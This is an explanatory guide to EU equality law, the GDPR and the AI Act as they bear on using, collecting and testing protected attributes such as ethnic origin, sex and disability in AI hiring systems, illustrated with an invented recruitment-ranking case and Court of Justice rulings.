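# Protected attributes in AI systems under EU law: what may be used, collected and tested

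## What the law protects and why the rules pull against each other

European Union (EU) law forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and disability. The ban applies whether an employer, a bank or a public office relies on artificial intelligence (AI) or a person decides alone. EU law also restricts the collection of data on many of the same characteristics, which makes it hard for an organisation to find out whether its AI system treats groups unequally. The rules come from equality law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Legislators wrote them years apart and for different purposes.

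An invented case helps show how the rules apply. An employer in the EU advertises several jobs and receives 10,000 applications. Its recruiters cannot read them all, so it buys ranking software from a vendor. The software scores and ranks applicants by comparing each application with the job description and with data on earlier hires. Recruiters read from the top and may overrule the software, but they will probably never read an application near the bottom. The application form asks for a name, an address, education and work history, but not ethnic origin.

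### Equality law

The most general ban on discrimination is Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties. Its grounds include sex, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion or belief, property, disability, age and sexual orientation. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and the Member States when they implement EU law. Lawyers still debate its effect between private parties, such as an employer and a job applicant. In *It's complicated*, a guide to the AI Act for computer scientists, Meding (2025) assumes it has some effect between them, because EU legislation can give concrete form to a general principle such as non-discrimination.

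For everyday purposes, the employer has to look to four directives, which rank lower in EU law. A directive is an EU law that Member States must write into national law, so a rejected applicant normally sues under a national statute. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial and ethnic origin in employment, social protection, education, and publicly available goods and services, including housing. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in working life and vocational training. Directive 2006/54 covers sex in employment, and Directive 2004/113 covers it in goods and services.

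Together these directives protect six characteristics, called the protected attributes: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Both directives of 2000 apply to private and public employers and expressly cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions. They therefore apply to the employer's ranking, whoever wrote the software. The directives set only a minimum, and a Member State may protect people more strongly, so the employer has to check its national law as well.

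Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. The software would discriminate directly if it took points off every applicant it classed as Roma. The better-treated person can be hypothetical, because the definition in Directive 2000/43 covers how someone else would have been treated. The victim does not have to show intent to discriminate, as Meding points out, and an employer cannot defend a claim by showing that nobody meant any harm.

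Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. For example, hiring software might give extra points for native-level fluency, which fewer members of an ethnic minority have, when the job is in a warehouse and involves little conversation. To justify such a rule, the employer needs to have a legitimate aim and the rule must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The same fluency requirement might be easy to justify for a newsreader. A gap between two groups may therefore require justification, but it does not by itself establish indirect discrimination.

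Software can reach a discriminatory result without any ethnic label, because other data can act as a proxy. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that correlates with a protected attribute and so can stand in for it. In a city where most members of a minority live in a few districts, the postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin.

### The GDPR

The GDPR protects people when others handle their personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It is a regulation, so it applies in every Member State without needing a national statute. It binds both firms and public bodies, whether they act as controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, or as processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. In the running case, the employer is the controller of its applicants' data, and the vendor may be a processor if it runs the software on the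 employer's instructions.

Article 9(1) of the GDPR sets stricter terms for special categories of data, or sensitive data for short, and forbids processing them unless an exception applies. These are data that reveal a person's race or ethnic origin, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, or membership of a trade union, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, an applicant's answer to a question about ethnic origin would be sensitive data. Processing includes merely collecting or storing the data, and there is no general exception for good motives.

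According to *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025), four of the six protected attributes are also special categories of data under the GDPR: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not, which makes testing for bias on those two considerably easier.

### The AI Act

The AI Act is in large part product safety law that also protects fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists its aims as a better-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Like the GDPR, the Act applies directly.

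Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, as the vendor of the ranking software does. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as the employer does. These definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Article 3*, depend on what an organisation does, so an employer that commissioned its own ranking tool and put it into service under its own name would also be a provider. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, includes providers outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market.

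The Act also defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience would probably fall outside that definition, but equality law and the GDPR would still apply to the employer that used it.

The Act's requirements depend on the risk. It prohibits certain practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, requires disclosure of things like deepfakes, and leaves most other systems largely alone. An AI system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The ranking software is a clear example. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, classifies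 a nearly identical tool as high-risk and notes that it could rank candidates of one gender, or disabled candidates, low. The recruiters can overrule the scores, but the system is still high-risk because the scores remain a primary input to the decision.

This guidance is not law. The Commission's wider guidelines on classification were still a draft on 29 May 2026, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. In *Recital 57* of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, the legislature warns that recruitment systems may perpetuate historical discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups, disabled people, or people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientations.

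The Act turns that concern into a duty to look for bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be examined for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and appropriate measures must be taken to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. For recruitment software, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 leaves a large gap by exempting most high-risk systems already on the market before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

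The older laws still apply. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific provisions on bias testing and on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out new systems. Until December 2027, the employer's legal risk comes mainly from equality law if its ranking discriminates and from the GDPR if its testing is careless.

### How testing for discrimination meets data protection

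Suppose the software ranks applicants from one ethnic minority below equally qualified applicants, though nobody intended it to. Even if the employer has never noticed the pattern, equality law forbids it unless the employer can justify the criterion that produces it. A rejected applicant may be able to prove the pattern with statistics, because Directive 2000/43 allows national rules to accept such evidence.

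Keeping ethnic origin out of the software, as the employer has done by never asking about it, does not prevent discrimination, because other data can act as proxies for it. Van Bekkum gives an example from public administration. An agency pays a smaller grant to students who live with their parents, and uses an AI system to pick out students who may have registered a false address. The system considers type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, none of which reveals ethnicity on its face.

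To find out whether the system nevertheless disadvantages an ethnic group, the agency can calculate how strongly each factor correlates with ethnicity. It can then try to predict the students' ethnicity from all three factors together, because a factor that shows no correlation by itself can contribute to discrimination in combination with others. If the prediction is accurate, the agency has found a proxy and must judge whether the system discriminates in the circumstances. Both calculations require data on the students' real ethnicity, as they would for a system with thousands of factors. The example is based on an audit of the Dutch student-finance agency, in which the auditors lacked sensitive data and tested for bias against non-protected categories instead.

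The employer is in the same position. It wants to compare interview rates for minority applicants and everyone else, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. It has 10,000 addresses and a ranking, but no record of ethnic origin.

An employer could ask applicants for sensitive data, but it would need an exception to the GDPR's ban on using such data. Explicit consent is one exception, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that it usually fails in hiring, because applicants may feel that they have to agree and the GDPR recognises only freely given consent. Other exceptions that might apply require an EU or national law that permits the use, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that permitted it for removing bias from AI systems.

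Equality law and the GDPR do not strictly contradict each other. Equality law forbids discriminatory results, but it does not require employers to collect the ethnic data that the GDPR forbids them to collect. An employer whose ranking happened to be fair would comply with both laws, but without that data no employer could know whether its ranking was fair. The AI Act makes this problem more pressing for vendors, because they must examine data for bias and may be unable to do so properly without information on the groups concerned.

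Even specialists found it hard to decide whether to relax the GDPR's ban for this purpose. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, say they changed their minds repeatedly. They argue that sensitive data would let organisations test their systems, which might give people more reason to trust them. But people may dislike having their religion or ethnicity on file, stored data can leak, and a firm could use an audit as a pretext to gather sensitive data for other ends. They add that having the data does not guarantee that an organisation can remove the bias. That last objection is weaker than the others, since a test can reveal a gap between groups, and give an employer reason to stop using a system, before anyone knows how to fix it. The risks of leaks and pretexts are real and are a reason for tight limits on access, reuse and storage.

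The two scholars left the choice to the political process, and the EU legislature has since made it. Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

### The questions the employer must answer

Ranking people by an attribute and using the same attribute to test the ranking are separate acts in law. The employer may have to keep ethnic origin out of the scores and still have a lawful way to use it in a test. It should therefore take each attribute through these questions in order:

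1. Does EU equality law cover the attribute, and does the GDPR class data about it as sensitive?
2. Does the law ban the planned use outright?
3. If it does not, may the attribute or a proxy for it affect the ranking?
4. May the employer or the vendor collect the attribute for testing, and on what legal ground?
5. How should they measure a gap between groups?
6. Which corrections to the software or the ranking are lawful?
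7. What evidence will prove to a court or a regulator that the employer acted lawfully?

The employer will need the vendor's help with several of these, because the employer holds the applications but the vendor probably holds the training data and knows how the scores are calculated.

### Legal milestones

- 29 June 2000: the Council adopts Directive 2000/43 on racial and ethnic origin.
- 27 November 2000: the Council adopts Directive 2000/78 on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment.
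- 25 May 2018: the GDPR begins to apply.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, after its signature on 13 June, the date in the records of EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.
- 27 July 2026: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and replaces the AI Act's first exception for bias testing, Article 10(5), with the wider Article 4a.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's requirements for high-risk recruitment systems begin to apply.

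## Working out which attributes and which data are covered

The employer first has to check each attribute against both equality law and the GDPR, because an attribute covered by one is often not covered by the other.

### Comparing the lists

| Attribute | Ground in the equality directives | Named in Article 21 of the Charter | Sensitive under Article 9(1) GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
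| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | No | Yes |
| Genetic data | No | Yes, as genetic features | Yes |
| Biometric data used to identify a person | No | No | Yes |
| Illness that is not a disability | No | No | Yes, as health data |
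| Language, property, social origin | No | Yes | No |
| Nationality | No | Yes, separately, in Article 21(2) | No |

The first four attributes cause the most trouble, because the employer must not discriminate on them but needs an exception to the GDPR's ban before it can ask about them.

The employer needs only an ordinary legal ground to process data on sex and age, so it would have little excuse for never comparing the interview rates of men and women, or of applicants over and under 50. Age deserves particular attention because it produces more Court of Justice rulings on Directive 2000/78 than any other ground, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which reviews the two directives of 2000.

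Conversely, political opinions and union membership are sensitive data but not protected grounds under the equality directives. Suppose the software takes points off applicants whose CVs mention a post in a trade union. That would not breach the directives, because the list of grounds in Directive 2000/78 is exhaustive and, according to the European Commission, "belief" covers religious, philosophical and spiritual beliefs but not political or trade union ones. In June 2026 the Court also held that an Italian officer's refusal of a compulsory vaccination was an opinion and not a belief, because the officer was challenging public health policy. The employer would still be processing sensitive data about the union member, however, and national labour law may well forbid the penalty.

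### Where each ground applies

Protection also depends on the field of life. This table shows what the EU's equality directives cover.

| Ground | Work and vocational training | Social protection | Education | Goods and services, including housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, including healthcare | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Partly: statutory social security, under Directive 79/7 | No | Yes |
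| Religion or belief | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Age | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

Hiring falls in the first column, so the employer has to consider all six grounds. If a landlord used similar software to rank prospective tenants, these directives would cover only ethnic origin and sex. National law often goes further, and sector-specific EU laws fill some of the gaps. For example, Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, forbids discrimination on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter against consumers seeking credit. Member States had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

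In 2008 the Commission tried to close the wider gap by proposing a directive that would extend protection on the last four grounds to social protection, education, and goods and services. According to the Council of the EU's 2025 progress report, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment*, a very large majority of governments support the directive, but the Council can adopt it only unanimously. The holdouts have raised concerns about its cost, legal clarity and effect on national powers, and one government wanted social protection and education removed.

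The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Equality ministers jointly asked it in July to reconsider, according to the European Commission's reply to them, and it did not withdraw the proposal. Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* (2025) named Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic as the countries still blocking it that December. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) show that ministers only took note of an update on 29 June 2026. Ireland, which took over the Council presidency two days later, is also seeking agreement, according to EPR's *Irish Presidency to Promote Employment of Persons with Disabilities* (2026). The directive's adoption remains too uncertain for anyone building a system to rely on.

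Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, so its list of grounds is open. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) describes it as the part of EU non-discrimination law with the widest scope. But the Charter does not make every unfair ranking a breach of EU law, and the Court has refused to use it to add grounds to Directive 2000/78.

In practice, it mainly affects disputes that EU law already covers. In Egenberger (C-414/16), a 2018 case about a job applicant rejected by a church employer, the Court held that a person can rely directly on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a dispute with a private employer. A national court must then set aside any national rule that conflicts with that ban.

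The Charter also matters because the software vendor's duty under Article 10 of the AI Act to examine data for bias extends to biases likely to harm fundamental rights. A vendor that found its software marking down applicants from poor families could not dismiss the finding just because no directive lists social origin.

### Ethnic origin and nationality

Directive 2000/43 does not define racial or ethnic origin, as training material by Justesen (2025) notes, so the Court has had to define it. The Court's starting point is its 2015 judgment in CHEZ (C-83/14), which traced ethnicity to the idea of social groups that share such things as nationality, religious faith, language, and cultural and traditional origins (quoted in de Vries, 2025, *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*).

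In that case, a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but elsewhere put them where customers could read them. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The Court held that the directive protected her too, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. So if the employer's software marks down everyone from a Roma district, an applicant who lives there but is not Roma may have a claim.

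Two years later the Court took a narrower view in Jyske Finans (C-668/15). A Danish credit company had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra proof of identity, as it did with customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. According to Math's summary of the case for legal training, the Court did not treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin, because it would not presume that each country has only one ethnic group. It found no indirect discrimination either, because it saw no disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin.

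A broad reading of that judgment would have let an organisation treat people from a hundred countries worse and argue that it had singled out no ethnic group. The Court largely closed this loophole in December 2025, in a case about Danish public housing (C-417/23).

Danish law requires neighbourhoods to reduce their share of public family housing if they have social problems, such as high unemployment or crime, and "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen who had lost their leases, or were at risk of losing them, argued that the requirement was ethnic discrimination. Denmark counts only the EU, the United States, Australia and a few other countries as Western, so the criterion puts people of Japanese and Somali descent in the same group.

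The Court of Justice of the EU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the press release on the judgment, sets out what a national court should look at:

- Nationality or country of birth is not enough on its own to establish someone's ethnic origin, though it can count alongside other factors.
- A criterion that covers several ethnic origins can still be directly or inseparably linked to ethnic origin.
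- The preparatory documents behind a law can help to show that a criterion is based on ethnic origin.
- Indirect discrimination does not require that only one ethnic group be at a disadvantage.

The Court left the decision on the Danish law to the Danish court. EU Law Analysis (2026) described the judgment as a step forward after a narrow line of cases, while *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026) criticised it. The judgment matters for software testing because a broad group such as "applicants of non-European descent" can support a claim even though its members have many different ethnic origins.

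Directive 2000/43 does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, as Rosenberg Khwaja notes in training material, and Directive 2000/78 contains the same exclusion. But EU free movement rules still forbid the employer to reject citizens of other Member States because of their nationality, and the Court has applied those rules to private employers since Angonese (C-281/98) in 2000. The exclusion is also a weak defence against a claim of ethnic discrimination. According to Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, most of the people affected in the Danish case were Danish citizens.

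### Disability

The leading definition of disability comes from HK Danmark (C-335/11), decided in 2013. Two Danish office workers, one with back pain and one with a whiplash injury, had lost their jobs after long sick leave. The Court defined disability as a long-term limitation, resulting from a physical, mental or psychological impairment, that in interaction with various barriers may hinder a person from taking part in professional life on an equal basis with other workers. An illness can therefore be a disability, whether or not it is curable, but a broken wrist that heals in six weeks normally will not be.

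An applicant who has never held a disability certificate can still meet this definition. The Danish law in the case let employers dismiss staff at short notice after 120 days of sick leave. The Court observed that disabled workers are more likely to be ill than others, and so more likely to fall under such a rule. Software that learns from attendance records could disadvantage them in the same way.

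The ban on disability discrimination also protects some people who are not disabled. In the Bervidi case, decided in September 2025, a worker asked for different hours to care for a severely disabled child. According to the European Commission, the Court held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination protected the worker. Software that marks down applicants who can work only fixed shifts may therefore need a justification if it disadvantages carers of disabled people.

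### Gender identity and combined grounds

None of the directives lists gender identity as a ground, but the ban on sex discrimination covers gender reassignment. The Court held in P v S (C-13/94) in 1996 that an employer may not dismiss someone because of it, and the preamble to Directive 2006/54 confirms that the ban applies. It is less clear whether EU law equally protects a non-binary applicant, or a trans applicant who has not sought reassignment, though some national laws do so expressly. Article 9 of the GDPR does not list gender identity either, but it covers information about medical transition as health data.

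The law protects people even less when their disadvantage comes from a combination of attributes. David Parris, a retired lecturer in Ireland, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme paid one only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60, and Irish law did not allow same-sex couples to do either until after Parris had passed that age. In Parris (C-443/15), the Court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation or on age. It then held that a rule that does not discriminate on either ground alone cannot discriminate on the two combined.

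Invented figures show why this matters for a ranking. Suppose that four groups of equal size apply for the employer's jobs and the software produces these interview rates:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| Men | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 18% | |

Testing by sex alone shows a gap of two percentage points, as does testing by age alone, but older women get interviews at half the rate of older men. After Parris, an older woman could not rely on the combination of sex and age as a separate ground. She could still claim sex discrimination and argue that she should be compared with men of her age, but a court might insist on comparing all women with all men. The Pay Transparency Directive, (EU) 2023/970, recognises discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected ground. Member States had to write the directive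 into national law by June 2026, but it covers pay, so it would not settle a dispute about who gets an interview.

### When ordinary data become sensitive

The employer may be processing sensitive data even though its form does not ask about ethnic origin, religion or health, because Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" ethnic origin and several other characteristics. The Court has interpreted the article broadly in three judgments.

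OT (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. A partner's name is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but readers can often deduce from it whether someone is in a same-sex relationship. The Court held that publishing data from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation counted as processing sensitive data.

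The following year, in Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), the Court considered Facebook's owner's practice of collecting data on users' visits to other websites and linking that data to their accounts. A visit to a dating site for gay people, for example, may reveal the visitor's sexual orientation. The Court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. It added that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

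Lindenapotheke (C-21/23, 2024) involved a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered a name, a delivery address and the product they wanted. The Court treated these details as health data even for medicines sold without a prescription. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the buyer, even though it might have been for someone else.

None of these cases concerned a job application. Some common items on an application can be tested against them:

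- **A name.** A surname may suggest ethnic origin and a first name may suggest religion. The Court has not held that an employer processes sensitive data merely by keeping a list of names in order to contact people. If the employer runs software that labels each applicant's likely ethnic origin from the name, the labels are almost certainly sensitive data, even where they are wrong.
- **A photo.** The preamble to the GDPR explains that photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that can identify a person. But a photo may also show skin colour, a headscarf or a wheelchair, and after the three judgments an employer cannot safely assume that such details are ordinary data. It can avoid the question by not asking for photos.
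- **A postcode.** Thousands of people may share one, so it usually reveals little about any one of them. Using it to estimate a journey to work is hard to describe as processing ethnic data, while using it to estimate ethnic origin is just that. The European Commission mentions postcodes as a possible proxy for sexual orientation as well.
- **A gap in a CV.** Two missing years could mean illness, childcare, unemployment, travel or prison, so the gap by itself reveals nothing definite. If the recruiter asks about it and the applicant mentions cancer treatment, the answer is health data. If the applicant mentions a prison sentence, separate restrictions in Article 10 of the GDPR apply.

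A postcode can also be a proxy in equality law without being sensitive data. A rule based on postcodes may put a group at a disadvantage even though nobody can tell from a postcode which applicants belong to that group.

### The objection that almost everything is sensitive

Critics of the broad reading argue that it has no clear limit. With enough data and computing power, a company can draw some inference about health, religion or ethnic origin from shopping, travel or writing style. If a probable inference is enough, nearly every personnel file contains sensitive data, and ordinary businesses must routinely rely on the exceptions in Article 9. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court in Lindenapotheke, thought that orders for non-prescription medicines supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about a customer's health and should not count as health data, but the Court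 disagreed. A very broad ban would also make it harder for employers to examine names and postcodes for bias.

Defenders of the broader reading reply that a narrower one would be easy to evade. A company that wanted to avoid gay customers could infer their orientation from browsing records and claim that it held no data on sexual orientation. This would harm the customers as much as asking them outright, and a wrong guess could hurt someone just as much.

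The facts of the three cases also suggest a limit. Each involved a fairly specific link between one person and one item: a named partner, a visit to a particular kind of website, an order for a particular medicine. A postcode with a 30% minority population is much weaker evidence about any one resident. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in its guidelines on targeting social media users that holding large amounts of data that could permit sensitive inferences does not automatically trigger Article 9. However, those guidelines predate the three judgments, and they give some weight to what the company actually does with the data. That is in tension with the Court's later view that a company's intentions are irrelevant.

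The defenders have the stronger argument about deliberate inference, but the critics are right that nobody can say exactly how probable an inference must be for data to count as sensitive. Until the Court clarifies this, the employer can reasonably treat names and addresses as ordinary data while it uses them only to contact people or work out travel times. It should treat them as sensitive as soon as anyone uses them to estimate a characteristic listed in Article 9, even to test for bias.

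### Ordinary data must still be necessary

The GDPR also limits the collection of data outside Article 9. An organisation may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and in January 2025 the Court of Justice applied that principle to gender in Mousse (C-394/23).

SNCF Connect, which sells French railway tickets online, required every customer to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns against discrimination, complained to the French data protection authority. The company argued that it needed the title to address customers properly. The Court replied that the company could transport passengers without knowing their titles and could write to everyone in neutral, inclusive terms. The company also cited night trains with carriages reserved for women, but these did not justify asking every customer on every route. The Court added that customers'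 rights may outweigh a company's interest in personalised messages, particularly where there is a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity.

The employer should therefore review any compulsory "Mr or Ms" box on its form. If it uses the answer only to address letters, it should delete the box or make it optional. Testing the ranking for sex bias is a different purpose and a better reason to ask, but the employer would still have to tell applicants why it was asking and consider whether a voluntary question or a sample of applicants would work just as well.

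## Uses of protected attributes that are banned outright

Once the employer has classified an attribute, it must check whether EU law bans the planned use outright. Equality law lets an organisation justify some rules that disadvantage a group, but an outright ban usually allows no justification and applies even if every group does equally well. Legislators aimed most of these bans at decisions, adverts and inferences about individuals, and rarely mentioned testing for bias, so a tester has to work out from the wording of each ban whether it also covers tests.

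### Inferring race or religion from faces and voices

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices. Most of these prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and they bind both providers and deployers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fines can reach €35 million or, for a large company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

Article 5(1)(g) is the prohibition that most directly concerns protected attributes. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The list does not include sex, age, disability or ethnic origin, though a court might well read ethnic origin into "race".

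Biometric data has a wider meaning in the AI Act than in the GDPR's list of sensitive data. It covers data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, even if nobody uses it to identify that person. A tool that analyses applicants' faces or voices in recorded interviews would therefore process biometric data.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

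The guidelines treat a system that claims to deduce race from a voice, or religion from a face or tattoos, as prohibited. A vendor could not avoid the ban by showing that its product was too inaccurate to work. But the Commission considers that the ban does not cover sorting people by skin or eye colour, or by clothing or accessories such as headscarves and crosses. An exception also covers minor features that another commercial service needs for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face.

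On the Commission's reading, Article 5(1)(g) would not cover software that marked down every applicant in a headscarf. Such software would almost certainly breach equality law, however, and Article 5(8) confirms that bans elsewhere in EU law still apply. Article 5(1)(g) also does not cover guessing ethnic origin from a surname, because a surname is not biometric data, but the guess would be sensitive data under the GDPR.

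### Labelling faces to test accuracy

Suppose a vendor sells a system that checks the identity of applicants in video interviews. To find out whether the system fails more often on darker skin, the vendor has to group test images by skin tone.

The guidelines give the vendor two reasons to think that Article 5(1)(g) allows this. The first is that skin colour is not race. The second is the article's express exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images. The European Commission explains that such labels help developers ensure their data represent all demographic groups, and may be needed to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of its examples is labelling biometric data so that an algorithm trained on skewed data does not give members of an ethnic group a lower chance of a job interview. On this reading, the exception covers labels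 for ethnic group. The Act's preamble gives a more cautious example, sorting images by hair or eye colour.

The exception has limits that matter to anyone building a test set:

- The vendor must have acquired the images lawfully. Article 5(1)(e) separately bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras.
- The GDPR still applies. Skin-tone labels attached to identifiable faces may reveal ethnic origin, so the vendor would need an exception to the ban on sensitive data, such as Article 4a of the AI Act.
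- Biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes is high-risk where Article 5 does not prohibit it. A company that sells a tool for labelling faces by ethnicity may therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements when they begin to apply.

Article 5(1)(g) does not apply when people label images by eye, because they are not using an AI system to categorise anyone. The Act also excludes research and testing on a system before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

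It is less clear whether the employer could run a race classifier over its own applicants' photos purely to test the ranking. A folder of photos is arguably a dataset, and the exception does not limit what the labels may be for. But the software would be assigning a race to each named applicant, which is the practice the ban describes. The employer also received the photos for hiring and might not be entitled to reuse them. The guidelines' recruitment example concerns training data and does not settle the question. The employer should not run such a test until a court has settled it.

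### Exploiting vulnerability, social scoring and reading emotions

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but the company need not have intended this. A chatbot that pressed people with dementia into taking out ruinous loans would clearly be banned. The employer's software normally falls outside this ban because it assesses applicants and does not try to change their behaviour. So does a test that compares results by age.

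Social scoring, under Article 5(1)(c), means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban does not mention specific protected attributes, but "personal characteristics" is broad enough to include them. The ban applies in both the public and private sectors if the score leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

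A score based on an applicant's CV and the job description is unlikely to fall under the ban. The employer would be much more likely to breach it if the vendor also bought records of applicants' unpaid bills or tracked their social media posts, and used this information to rank applicants lower. Testing such a score for bias would not in itself breach the ban, provided the test had no consequences for the people whose data it used.

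The employer should also check its interview software against Article 5(1)(f), which bans the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban doesn't mention any protected attribute either. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment, so the employer may not use software that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces or voices. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't apply to software that judges the tone of a cover letter.

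Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two further bans to Article 5, one on sexual images made without consent and one on child sexual abuse material. Neither refers to a protected attribute. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### Fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A controller may make one only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Article 22(4) also bars basing such a decision on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases the controller must have suitable safeguards in place.

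After the Court of Justice's judgment in SCHUFA (C-634/21), Article 22 may well apply to the employer even though its recruiters can overrule the software. A German credit agency had calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Similarly, if no recruiter opens the application of someone ranked 9,000th, the software has in effect rejected that applicant.

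The employer should therefore assume that Article 22(4) applies to its ranking. Applicants can rarely give free consent, so the employer would need a specific law before letting sensitive data affect the scores. Keeping that data out takes more than deleting a few columns, because a CV may mention a trade union post or voluntary work for a church, and software that reads the whole text may use those details.

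Article 22(4) does not stop the employer from comparing interview rates by ethnic origin after the ranking, because the comparison is not used to decide anything about an applicant. It is less clear whether Article 22(4) stops the vendor from using ethnic data during training to reduce bias if the finished software never receives an applicant's ethnic origin. The vendor can argue that each decision is based only on what the software receives about that applicant. A critic can reply that the sensitive data shaped the scoring formula. The wording supports the vendor somewhat better, since it concerns decisions and not software development, but it does not rule out the critic's reading.

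### Advertising on online platforms

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, bans online platforms such as social networks from showing people adverts, including job adverts, based on profiling that uses sensitive data. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their interests or behaviour. The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024, though small platforms are exempt from this article unless they reach a very large audience.

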